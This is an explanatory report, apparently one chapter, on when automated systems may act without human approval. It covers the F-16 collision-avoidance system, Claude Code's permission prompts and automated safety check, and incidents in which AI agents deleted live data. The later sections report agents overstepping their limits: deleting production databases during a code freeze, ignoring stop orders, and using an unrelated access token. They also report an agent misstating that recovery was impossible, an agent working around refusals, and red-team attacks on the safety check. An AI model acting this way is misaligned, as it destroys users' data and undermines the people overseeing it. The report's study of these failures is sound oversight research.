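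It is less clear which veto the crew had in the Tornado case. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch, which suggests prior approval. Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode, which would have given the crew only a timed veto. In either case, they had about a minute, and most of their information came from the computer they were supposed to check.

Before the F/A-18 was shot down, the launchers had been put on standby, so the automatic system could not fire without a person's prior approval. The order to make the launchers ready gave that approval by accident. The crew could then have overridden the system and aborted the interceptor in flight, but they had little reason to if they believed it was heading for a missile.

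## A fighter-jet recovery system that acts without asking

Patriot crews could abort a mistaken shot, but they had little time and little reason to think it was a mistake. The US Air Force also lets software act first in its F-16 fighters, with much better results. When a jet is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control without waiting for the pilot's approval, pulls the jet up and then returns control to the pilot.

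The system is designed to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while distracted, disoriented or unconscious. The Air Force estimated that such crashes caused 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of F-16 losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*. The system came out of nearly three decades of research by Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force began installing it in autumn 2014.

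### Why the software cannot wait for a yes

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 then fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A recorded voice called "altitude" and then "pull up". His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

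The student had been less than four seconds from death, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. The instructor didn't know at first whether the software had saved the student or he had woken up in time. They worked it out afterwards from the cockpit recording.

This pilot would have died if the system had needed his approval before acting. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), a pilot is incapacitated for 28 seconds after such a blackout. The jet was descending at more than 900 feet a second, so it would have needed over 25,000 feet of altitude for him to recover in time, but it started with about 17,000.

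A disoriented pilot is awake and could answer a request, but the answer might be wrong. A pilot who feels sure the jet is flying level could refuse a needed recovery, which would be a false block. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, consider human approval more suitable when decisions are far apart in time, as in route planning.

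Earlier systems only warned the pilot. The 2025 paper credits them with a remarkable reduction in accidents, but a warning helps only if the pilot can respond to it. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that any further large reduction in crashes would require a system that also flew the aircraft. In work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) found in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* that pilots of small civilian aircraft often ignore or switch off warnings that sound too frequently.

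### How the software picks its moment

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* divides such a system into a monitor and a controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground elevations, and the controller flies the escape. The F-16's controller has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity.

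The monitor repeatedly simulates the path the jet would take if a recovery began immediately. As long as that path clears the terrain by a set buffer, the software does nothing, however steep the dive. A course that leads into the ground isn't enough to trigger a recovery, since a pilot diving at a target is often on such a course. When the simulated path touches the buffer, the software flies the recovery, and it stops as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

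Hobbs and colleagues express this with two sets. Let C contain every state in which the jet has not hit the ground, and let φ(t; x) be the jet's state t seconds after it begins the recovery from state x. The safe set is then

S = {x : φ(t; x) is in C for all t ≥ 0}

A car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall is in C, because it hasn't crashed, but not in S, because braking can no longer prevent a crash. The software has to act while the jet is still inside S, but as close to the edge as it can, so that it interrupts the pilot as rarely as possible.

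To find out how close, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They measured the "time available", which is zero if a recovery starting now would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that comes after an alert pilot would have acted, so they did not count it as a nuisance. At the speed the student was falling, 1.5 seconds was about 1,350 feet.

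Waiting this long also makes the pilot's inaction informative. With most timed vetoes, someone who doesn't object may agree, not have looked, or be asleep. But an alert pilot with 1.5 seconds left would already have pulled up, so one who hasn't is probably unconscious or unaware of the danger. The Minuteman launch timer depends on a similar inference, that crews who stay silent in a nuclear war are probably dead.

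An aircraft can wait this long only if it can maneuver sharply. LeClair and colleagues note that autopilots on civilian aircraft generally command less than twice the force of gravity, so they have to begin a recovery earlier, when an alert pilot may still be planning to turn away. On slower aircraft, the software can wait longer if it has several escape routes, such as climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right, and engages only when the last usable one is about to be lost. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans to put such a system on airliners in the near future.

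### Why preventing the crash comes last

The designers ranked three rules, and preventing collisions was the lowest. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements under each, including these:

| Priority | Rule | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | Stay off if a supporting subsystem has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the jet is too slow; let the pilot interrupt a recovery |
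| 2 | Do not interfere | Stay off during landings; let the pilot choose the level of protection or switch the system off |
| 3 | Prevent collisions | Recover when the projected recovery path meets the terrain plus a buffer; stop once the jet will clear it |

The designers accepted some missed recoveries (always failures) to avoid unwanted ones (never failures). If the navigation unit fails, for instance, the software might roll the jet upside down and "pull up" into the ground. The software therefore shuts off when it cannot verify which way up the jet is, even though the pilot might need it a moment later.

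This order makes sense because one error is worse than the other. If the software fails to save a pilot, the pilot is usually no worse off than without it, unless the pilot took extra risks because it was there. A recovery that causes a crash kills someone who was safe. LeClair and colleagues draw the same distinction and cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose automatic nose-down system contributed to two fatal crashes. They conclude that the makers of a ground-avoidance system must show both that it prevents collisions and how rarely it could cause one.

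The third rule depends on the second. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", or needless recovery, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A more cautious system that intervened earlier could therefore save fewer people. This is close to Feaver's paradox of control.

Pilots can override the system by interrupting a recovery. They can also start one themselves, or select a mode for low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because it had an off switch and because the manoeuvre was simple and matched their training.

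The override is less useful in poor visibility. In clear daylight, a pilot can see that there is no hill ahead and take back control. In cloud, LeClair and colleagues point out, the pilot would have to check other instruments to tell whether a recovery was mistaken, which takes time near the ground. An unconscious pilot cannot override the recovery, which is the desired outcome.

### Thirteen pilots saved, and an unknown number of false alarms

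Hobbs and Li credited Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by 2023. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an apparently earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes an expansion and upgrade of the system but gives no newer total. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

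These saves are more convincing than most claims of averted disasters because the software acts only when a crash is seconds away. A few of the pilots might have pulled up in time, but the unconscious student could not have.

The FAA VAIL Project says that F-16s had no controlled flights into terrain for more than eight years after the Air Force installed the system. This claim comes from a summary on a software project's website, not an accident investigation, and it covers only one type of crash. The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. The system is also not designed to prevent some collisions. For example, LeClair and colleagues say it is deliberately inactive when the aircraft's landing gear is down.

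Needless recoveries are harder to count. LeClair and colleagues say that military users expect some because of technical limits and the demands of combat flying. According to NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy*, testers flew low through West Virginia to check for false collision warnings before the F-35 received the system. But a successful test flight is weak evidence about rare errors.

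LeClair and colleagues propose that recovery software for small civilian aircraft should make no more than one needless recovery per 1,000 hours of cruising over mountains. Errors that create a risk of collision should occur at most once per 100,000 hours in cruise and once per 10,000 hours near airports. Their experimental system flew for 61.3 hours with what they call low nuisance rates. Even if it had made no needless recoveries, a test that short could not rule out a rate of one every 20 hours.

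The proposed limit is also more permissive than it sounds. American general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, from all causes. Over the same number of hours, a system that just met the limit would make 100 needless recoveries. Even if it prevented all of those accidents, about 99% of its interventions would be unnecessary. Patriot's share of mistaken engagements was far lower, but each one killed someone, whereas a needless climb normally wastes a few seconds. Frequent errors by Auto GCAS are acceptable as long as they are harmless and don't annoy pilots into switching it off.

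LeClair and colleagues measure the system's overall effect with a risk ratio, the number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it. Suppose 100 aircraft would crash without Auto GCAS. With it, five crash in conditions it was not designed for, two crash despite a recovery attempt, and one crashes because of a mistaken recovery. The ratio is 8/100, or 0.08. Any value below 1 means fewer crashes overall, but the one crash the system caused would still need separate attention under the rule to do no harm.

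### When an AI agent could act first

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so its record is not evidence that an AI agent would be reliable. The conditions that justify letting it act without approval are more relevant, and a general-purpose agent meets few of them.

The F-16 software can perform only one manoeuvre, which engineers tested thoroughly in advance, whereas an agent with access to a server can combine commands in ways nobody has tried. The recovery also takes only seconds, after which the pilot can carry on with the mission, but an agent may work for hours, and stopping it does not restore what it has deleted.

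Errors are also easier to measure in a jet than in an AI agent. Engineers can replay the flight data and calculate whether the jet was about to hit the ground. Whether an agent should have deleted a backup may depend on facts that emerge weeks later, and an error rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another. Doing nothing in a dive is almost certainly fatal, while most of an agent's proposed actions can wait for someone to review them.

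Some of an agent's actions could still meet these conditions, such as moving old backups to cheap storage when a server's disk will fill in four hours and the engineer is asleep. The move is a single step that the company can test beforehand, and it can be reversed, whereas deleting the backups would not qualify because it can't be undone. The software can also measure how fast the disk is filling. If the move takes half an hour, the agent could sound an alarm at once and wait about three and a quarter hours before starting, which would give the engineer as long as possible to respond while leaving a 15-minute margin. The engineer could also halt the move or reverse it later.

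The design could also be applied with an AI agent in the pilot's place. In an F-16, simple software checks a complicated human and intervenes only when the aircraft is about to become unsafe. Hobbs and Li think the same arrangement is the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced flight controllers, including neural networks. Engineers would verify the small supervising program thoroughly and would not have to repeat that work whenever the complex system it supervises changed. A company could likewise let an agent work freely while a short, fixed program blocked commands that crossed a defined limit.

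This requires a limit that someone can write down and a fallback that is always safe. An F-16 can climb to safety, but halting an agent halfway through a database change may leave the data unusable. The supervising program would also have to predict the results of an action, as the one in the jet does. A check that only confirmed that some backup remained would let the agent delete the last good copy as long as a damaged one was left. A better check would determine before each deletion whether the company could still restore its data afterwards, which requires someone to have tested the remaining backups.

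## Permission prompts in coding agents

The F-16's recovery system acts without asking the pilot, whereas coding agents at first asked permission for almost everything. A coding agent writes and edits programs for a developer, which involves running shell commands, typed instructions that can do anything from running a test to erasing a disk. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. After finding that users approved nearly all of these permission prompts, Anthropic began replacing many of them with an automated check in August 2026.

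### What users do with the prompts

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent can read and search files freely, because reading changes nothing. When it wants to run a command, it shows the developer the command's text and waits. The developer can approve the command, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. Because this is prior approval, the agent may stop a minute after the developer leaves for lunch and do nothing more until they return.

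In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts.

People who review requests carefully can still have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer approves 97, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rejected plans show that users will say no to the agent. But users also commonly send back a plan to ask for a different design, so even a perfect reviewer would reject more plans than commands.

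By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. This is another example of Feaver's paradox of control, since users removed a cumbersome restriction.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and counted inadequate user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little to judge the command (some reports had both problems).

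### An automated check in place of the prompt

In "auto mode", a second AI model decides whether most shell commands may run. Edits to files inside the project folder skip this check, because developers can review and undo them with version control. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

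The check screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and assesses whether the user authorized them. It once blocked Claude from using a role with full administrative control after an Anthropic employee had asked it to set up read-only access to billing data.

The check works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged and can let it through. In March Anthropic published error rates for both:

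| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' daily work, and the 52 overreaching ones came from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Adding the second stage nearly eliminated false blocks but more than doubled the share of harmful actions that got through, so Anthropic accepted more never failures to avoid a large number of always failures. The 17% figure is imprecise because nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

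A false block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

An agent that tries again after a refusal may end up doing what the user meant to forbid. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the original refusal. A user who refuses a command may object to the method or to the goal, and a prompt with two buttons doesn't record which. Anthropic instructs Claude not to work around a block, but Claude still has to interpret what the block was meant to prevent.

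Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on August 14. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. In this mode, software approves the agent's actions beforehand instead of the user, who can still override the agent by interrupting it.

### The study with 1,053 testers

To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands.

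Anthropic gives enough figures to reconstruct every combination of answers:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the software check caught 937, or 89%. The earlier calculation of when a veto is worth having uses these two rates. Both judged the same commands, so the gap can't be due to one having easier commands to judge.

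Letting a command run only if neither the person nor the automated check objected would have stopped 943 commands in this study (800 + 6 + 137), or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. That gain would have required a prompt for every command. If people's errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed (13.6%), but they caught only six. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Shared mistakes also made Citibank's three approvers little better than one.

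Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue. The decline would be firm experimental evidence of fatigue if the dangerous prompt had been timed at random, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the timing. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing the dangerous one may have been those who read least from the start.

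Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have already been in the habit of clicking yes from their own work, failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to care.

That last possibility is the study's main weakness. The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone who could lose a year of their own work might read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

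Anthropic also sells the product that did well. It chose which commands counted as dangerous, and if those resembled what it had built the check to detect, the comparison favoured the check. It doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the study measures only one of the two errors a reviewer can make. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but they seem less likely to explain the whole gap, since developers at their own desks would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the check.

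### Harm and output in ordinary use

Anthropic also compared the two modes using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant anything at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

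Users chose their own mode, so this comparison is not an experiment. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes do serious damage, so they would show more harm even if both modes were equally safe.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session was flagged. The result still has some value because it comes from real projects and the gap persisted at every level of severity Anthropic tested, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

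Among Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes. Busy developers with plenty of routine work have the most to gain from switching to auto mode, so its users might have shipped more anyway. But some increase is plausible, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval can work while its user is away. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the results in the morning. Under manual approval, the first prompt after everyone went home would have stopped the work until the next day.

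Two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks, so their results are evidence about the check more than about people. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses that Anthropic then worked on, and the check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack Claude through instructions planted in material it read, and never succeeded with auto mode on. The check explains little of that result, because only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against the same generation of models with no check.

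### How developers decide what to read

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 47.7% of those asked about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in seven, which suggests that developers don't reliably do this.

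Some of the difference may be self-flattery, but people may also not notice when their attention lapses. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, which is a sensible way to use limited attention, but some realized only afterwards that they had stopped checking. A third of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the true share is probably higher.

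Developers who review code carefully often approve commands without the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing code is an established part of a programmer's job, and the code stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer needs, whereas a command's effects may never appear in the code.

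Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. An employer's warning email after an incident would therefore probably do little to improve review. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

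In the survey, developers who inspect diffs, which list a program's changed lines, were less likely to approve destructive commands without checking them carefully. This doesn't establish that inspecting diffs makes developers more careful, since careful developers may be more likely to inspect diffs.

### Whether fewer prompts would be safer

If attention is limited, asking about everything could be more dangerous than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out for a simulated reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action at the nth review is

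r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 25))

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then its accuracy falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Turan combined this reviewer with an AI filter that scored 125 mostly difficult actions for risk. When the filter sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, that share fell to 42%, because the reviewer had done fewer reviews by the time it reached the dangerous actions.

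Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows that extra oversight can backfire, but not how often it does. The assumption about a fresh reviewer is also far too generous if Anthropic's testers are typical. Suppose a filter selects 20 of 100 commands for review, including 90% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who catches 17% of the dangerous commands selected would stop about 15% of all dangerous commands, which is three times what a tired reviewer catches but still very little. Cutting the number of prompts helps only to the extent that reviewers examine the remaining ones properly.

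### Showing the consequences

An ordinary prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send summary totals, but no raw invoices, to an auditor. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the action are both permitted, but the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

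In one experiment, 80 volunteers each saw one of four versions of a permission prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw a complete log of the agent's earlier steps and the user's original instructions approved 32.5%. Those who saw the same facts organized into a statement of what the action would do approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further improvement from organizing it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

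Better prompts also had drawbacks on the "always" side. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the fourth version, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. At that pace, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, which few developers would tolerate for long.

The most useful information about a shell command may be what it does when run. The same "clean up" command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on how each project defines it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs a command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the effects to an AI reviewer, and keeps the result only if the reviewer approves. In one test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 61.8% of harmless commands without the report and 1.0% with it, and it also let through less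 harm with the report. Making the reviewer stricter or laxer could not reduce both kinds of error at once. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy, because the system cannot undo effects outside it, such as a sent message.

### Letting users set the rules

Users could also decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task.

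People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group, whose model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to them, blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and blocked only about 40%.

The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Some of these approvals may have reflected what people wanted. Nearly everyone in all three groups agreed to an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, so Yan's figures probably overstate how often people made a mistake.

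In the second group, the model had referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. An automated check that finds a dangerous action and then asks the user about it stops the action only if the user refuses. If Anthropic's check had passed its 937 blocks to testers who answered as they did in the study, they would have stopped only 137 dangerous commands, or 13% of the total. People would probably take a rare warning more seriously than a routine prompt, but these results help explain why Claude Code normally returns a block to the agent first.

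Reviewers in these smaller experiments caught much more than Anthropic's testers did:

| Study | Harmful requests shown to each person | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

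The tasks, the people and the meaning of "harmful" all differed, so the table doesn't isolate one cause. But someone who meets a suspicious request every minute or two has good reason to keep looking, while a developer may go weeks without seeing one. Patriot crews also had difficulty staying alert for rare events. Tests in which half the requests are unsafe are therefore a poor guide to how well people would catch them at work.

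### Agents that learn when to ask

Another approach is to let the agent learn each developer's preferences. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. They then built an agent that records a developer's approvals and refusals and asks less often about actions similar to those the developer has approved. It enforces fixed prohibitions separately, so repeated approvals cannot weaken them.

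In a small test with invented developer histories, Hedwig checked in six times with a cautious developer, including all four times an AI judge considered necessary. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, checked in twice, and the judge considered both necessary. With a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four questions the judge considered unnecessary. The test covered 11 file changes, too few to show which system would do better in general.

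Salerno and colleagues raise the more basic objection that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. An agent that treats every approval as a sign of trust would then learn to ask less often when the user had merely stopped reading. Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and software that learned from those answers would have treated such commands as acceptable to them. How long someone spent reading a request, or whether they opened the affected file, would be better evidence of a considered decision.

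Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of automation erodes the skills and attention that oversight requires. They recommend adding deliberate friction to the software to slow people down, training people to recognize fatigue, and rotating reviewers. Friction on every command would lead users to switch the prompts off again, so it makes most sense for a small number of consequential actions.

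Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the study, since the testers failed at routine approval, which is different from setting aside ten minutes for one important change. But if Mitchell and colleagues are right, a developer who leaves all the ordinary commands to the check will gradually become worse at judging the important ones.

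## When AI agents damaged live systems

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study appeared on testers' screens but never ran. In four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, agents did delete things that people were using. Three involved "production", engineers' term for the live version of a system, as opposed to the copies they use for development and testing. In every case someone had reason to expect the agent to ask first or leave the live system alone.

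### Instructions the agents could ignore

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from a user's description, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI. Lemkin was trying out the service in what NDTV calls a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

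This was nominally prior approval, but it depended entirely on the agent following written instructions. In the terms Lewis and Tertrais use for nuclear weapons, the agent had the ability to change the database but not the authority.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups that users could restore with one click, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. A user who believes false information about recovery may needlessly give up or start rebuilding by hand. However, The Stack quotes a warning that a Replit rollback discards later edits and database changes along with the mistake.

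Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a Mac mini to manage her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). This worked for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when she connected her main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails. 3DTested reports that she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, but it kept going. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer. It is unclear whether she got the emails back.

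Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives "context compaction" as the likely cause. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses the older parts of a session when it gets too long. Yue's main inbox was large, and compaction apparently removed her instruction to wait. Her weeks of testing didn't reveal the problem, presumably because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. A more obedient model would not have helped, because it couldn't have followed an instruction it no longer had.

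Yue had two forms of veto, prior approval and an override, but both worked only if the agent read a message and complied. Killing the processes didn't require the agent's cooperation, but she had to run to the computer to do it, and agents can do a lot of damage in that time. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, an agent would delete about 4,700 files if the user took ten seconds to reach the keyboard.

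Both agents produced apologies afterwards, and Replit's wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Such messages are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause.

### Permissions that let agents skip approval

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* recounts a February 2026 Financial Times report that Kiro instead deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours, mostly for customers in parts of mainland China.

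Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change. But it was running with its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than they should have been, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

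Amazon is right that automation can fail badly without AI. The Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* called the December outage far less severe than a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which took ChatGPT offline. Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

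But the misconfigured role explains only why nobody had to approve Kiro's action, not why a request to fix a minor bug led Kiro to delete a whole environment. A human engineer with the same permissions could have done that too, but probably wouldn't have. Both the permissions and the agent's choice of action contributed, and correcting either would probably have prevented the outage.

Excessive permissions also played a part at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident on April 24, 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's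 cloud provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent's rules forbade destructive commands in Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's programming interface is far more destructive, but it isn't a Git command, so the rule as written did not cover it.

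Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that automated scripts rely on this behaviour. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

Crane complained that every Railway token gave access to everything. Abdelwahab said narrower tokens existed but admitted that the website didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Either way, this token gave far more access than its purpose required.

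Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups with the volume, so they seemed to be gone as well. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway eventually recovered everything, as Tom's Hardware confirms, so the lasting harm was several days of disruption rather than the three months of lost data that early articles described.

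### Causes in 290 reports of damaged files

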